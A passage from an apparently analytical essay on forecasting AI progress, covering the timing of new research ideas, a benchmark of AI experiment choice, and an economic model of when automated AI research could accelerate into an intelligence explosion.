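A simpler assumption, that such ideas come at random at a constant rate, gives similar numbers. Two since 2010 suggest an average of one every eight years, and a 31% chance of another within three years. Alexander's list also includes the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, which he dates to 1967. Counting from then gives three ideas in 59 years and a 14% chance of another within three years, but for most of that time far fewer people were working on neural networks. If progress needs a new idea, its timing is therefore less certain, but the wait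 may not be long.

Alexander also expects companies to put a new idea to use quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of the delay to building larger models, and companies now have the computing power. The history of reasoning training supports his view, since models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad ten months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

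His other argument is that companies have little reason to gamble on new methods while larger models keep improving. If progress stopped, he thinks they would try the many methods already proposed and within months find one that works. It can take much longer than that. In the work on prime gaps, a promising plan for lowering the bound of 246 was in print for twelve years before anyone carried it out. But AI companies would be searching much harder than mathematicians were.

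One reader who replied on Astral Codex Ten, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that training a model to imitate text can never produce a system that keeps learning from experience, as people do. Another answers that models already learn by trial and error during training, and that developers stop updating the parameters afterwards for practical reasons. A further objection is that models are bad at "hyperpolation", or extending a pattern in a direction that no existing example covers. If either objection is right, present methods are not enough, but neither gives any reason to think that finding a replacement would take decades.

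A different critic distrusts such forecasts altogether because so many past predictions of the form "technology Y by year X" have failed. Those predictions are also a reasonable reference class, but the critic doesn't count how many came true, and people remember failures better than successes.

### How good AI is at choosing experiments

AI systems could themselves speed up the supply of ideas. TasteVal measures one skill this requires, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. To separate this skill from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn have the model under test describe experiments only in words, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one data-centre chip.

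They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. A model's score, the compute multiplier, compares the model with the best human attempt at each task. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Among 20 models, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

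The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be correct, because late in a project a slightly better result can take many more hours. If an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that is always 0.1 ahead finishes with 1.1. That is only 10% better than the expert, but the model reached 1.0 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. The multiplier better measures how much computing a company could save, while the final score better indicates whether models find things that people would not.

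None of this required much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, perhaps because inventing something may not help much in a 40-hour project. Models might also make a large advance without inventing a major component, since the transformer itself was largely a new combination and modification of existing parts.

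The tasks also leave out choosing which problem to work on. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### When feedback outweighs harder ideas

If AI helps to improve AI, each advance makes the next one easier to find. But researchers also use up the easier ideas. Bloom and colleagues found that new ideas were getting harder to find in many fields, and estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

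Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare the two effects with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The quality of AI software, A, grows at the rate g = E^λ / A^β, where E is the total research effort, including work done by AI. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.

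Their article covers the case in which AI does all the research. The same equation can also cover partial automation:

1. Let human effort grow at a rate n, and suppose that each 1% rise in A increases total effort by a further s%. Effort then grows at the rate n + sg.
2. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ(n + sg) = βg.
3. Writing r for λ/β and solving for g gives g = rn / (1 − sr).
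4. If AI does no research, s is 0 and g = rn. Progress then stays exponential only if human effort keeps growing.
5. If sr is between 0 and 1, AI's help multiplies the growth rate by 1 / (1 − sr).
6. If sr is greater than 1, no constant rate is possible. Each advance adds more effort than the next one needs, and growth speeds up.

Moore's law is an example of the fourth step. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, in continuous terms, while research effort grew by about 7%, so r was about 5. This figure counts all research spending, including equipment, and would be lower for researchers alone.

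With full automation, s is 1, so growth speeds up if r is greater than 1. The table assumes that β is 1, human effort has stopped growing, and software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 8.9 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.4 years |
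| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.4 years |

A modest difference in r can therefore decide between a slowdown and an explosion, and the estimates are too imprecise to predict which will happen. For three areas of AI research, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast and some of the gains from better methods depended on that growth.

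Full automation has not happened. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index adds about 0.09 to research effort on a logarithmic scale. Progress would need 0.154 to sustain itself, so sr in the equation above is roughly 0.58.

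Even at that level, a given growth in human effort would eventually produce about 2.4 times as much progress as it would without AI's help, because the multiplier in the fifth step is 1 / (1 − 0.58). Ideas could therefore come faster than before, contrary to the burst argument's assumption, even without an explosion.

Jaffe and Sherburn add better choice of experiments to that estimate and calculate that, with all research automated, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that the rate measured on small tasks also applies to the largest models.

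The equation leaves out other limits. Large training runs can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers there are. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models to be useful, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. And if a company automated everything except one slow task, that task would limit how fast the rest could go.

### What mathematicians expect

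Mathematicians have watched AI improve in their own subject, and they disagree about what comes next. In notes for a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Williamson reports that several colleagues expected the big AI companies to lose interest in mathematics soon. The general feeling was that the upheaval would settle down and mathematics would go back to roughly how it had been for the last fifty years. Williamson considers this wishful thinking and calls continued improvement "the most rational hypothesis at the moment".

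The colleagues predicted that companies would move on from mathematics, and a field can slow when people leave it, as research on foliations did in the 1970s. So far the companies have done the opposite. OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, three months after the lecture, and Alpöge announced the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The companies could still move on when mathematics stops being a good way to show what their models can do. Even then, the models' general abilities might keep improving.

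Williamson expects more progress because nobody has a good theory of why the models work as well as they do, which leaves past performance as the best available guide. METR's time horizons are especially relevant because mathematical research takes people so long. This is a sound reason to expect improvement rather than an imminent halt, but it gives much less support to any particular rate, because without a theory we also don't know where the limits are. Williamson thinks the First Proof tests give mathematicians the most complete picture of what models can do, but the tests began only in February 2026, too recently to extrapolate from.
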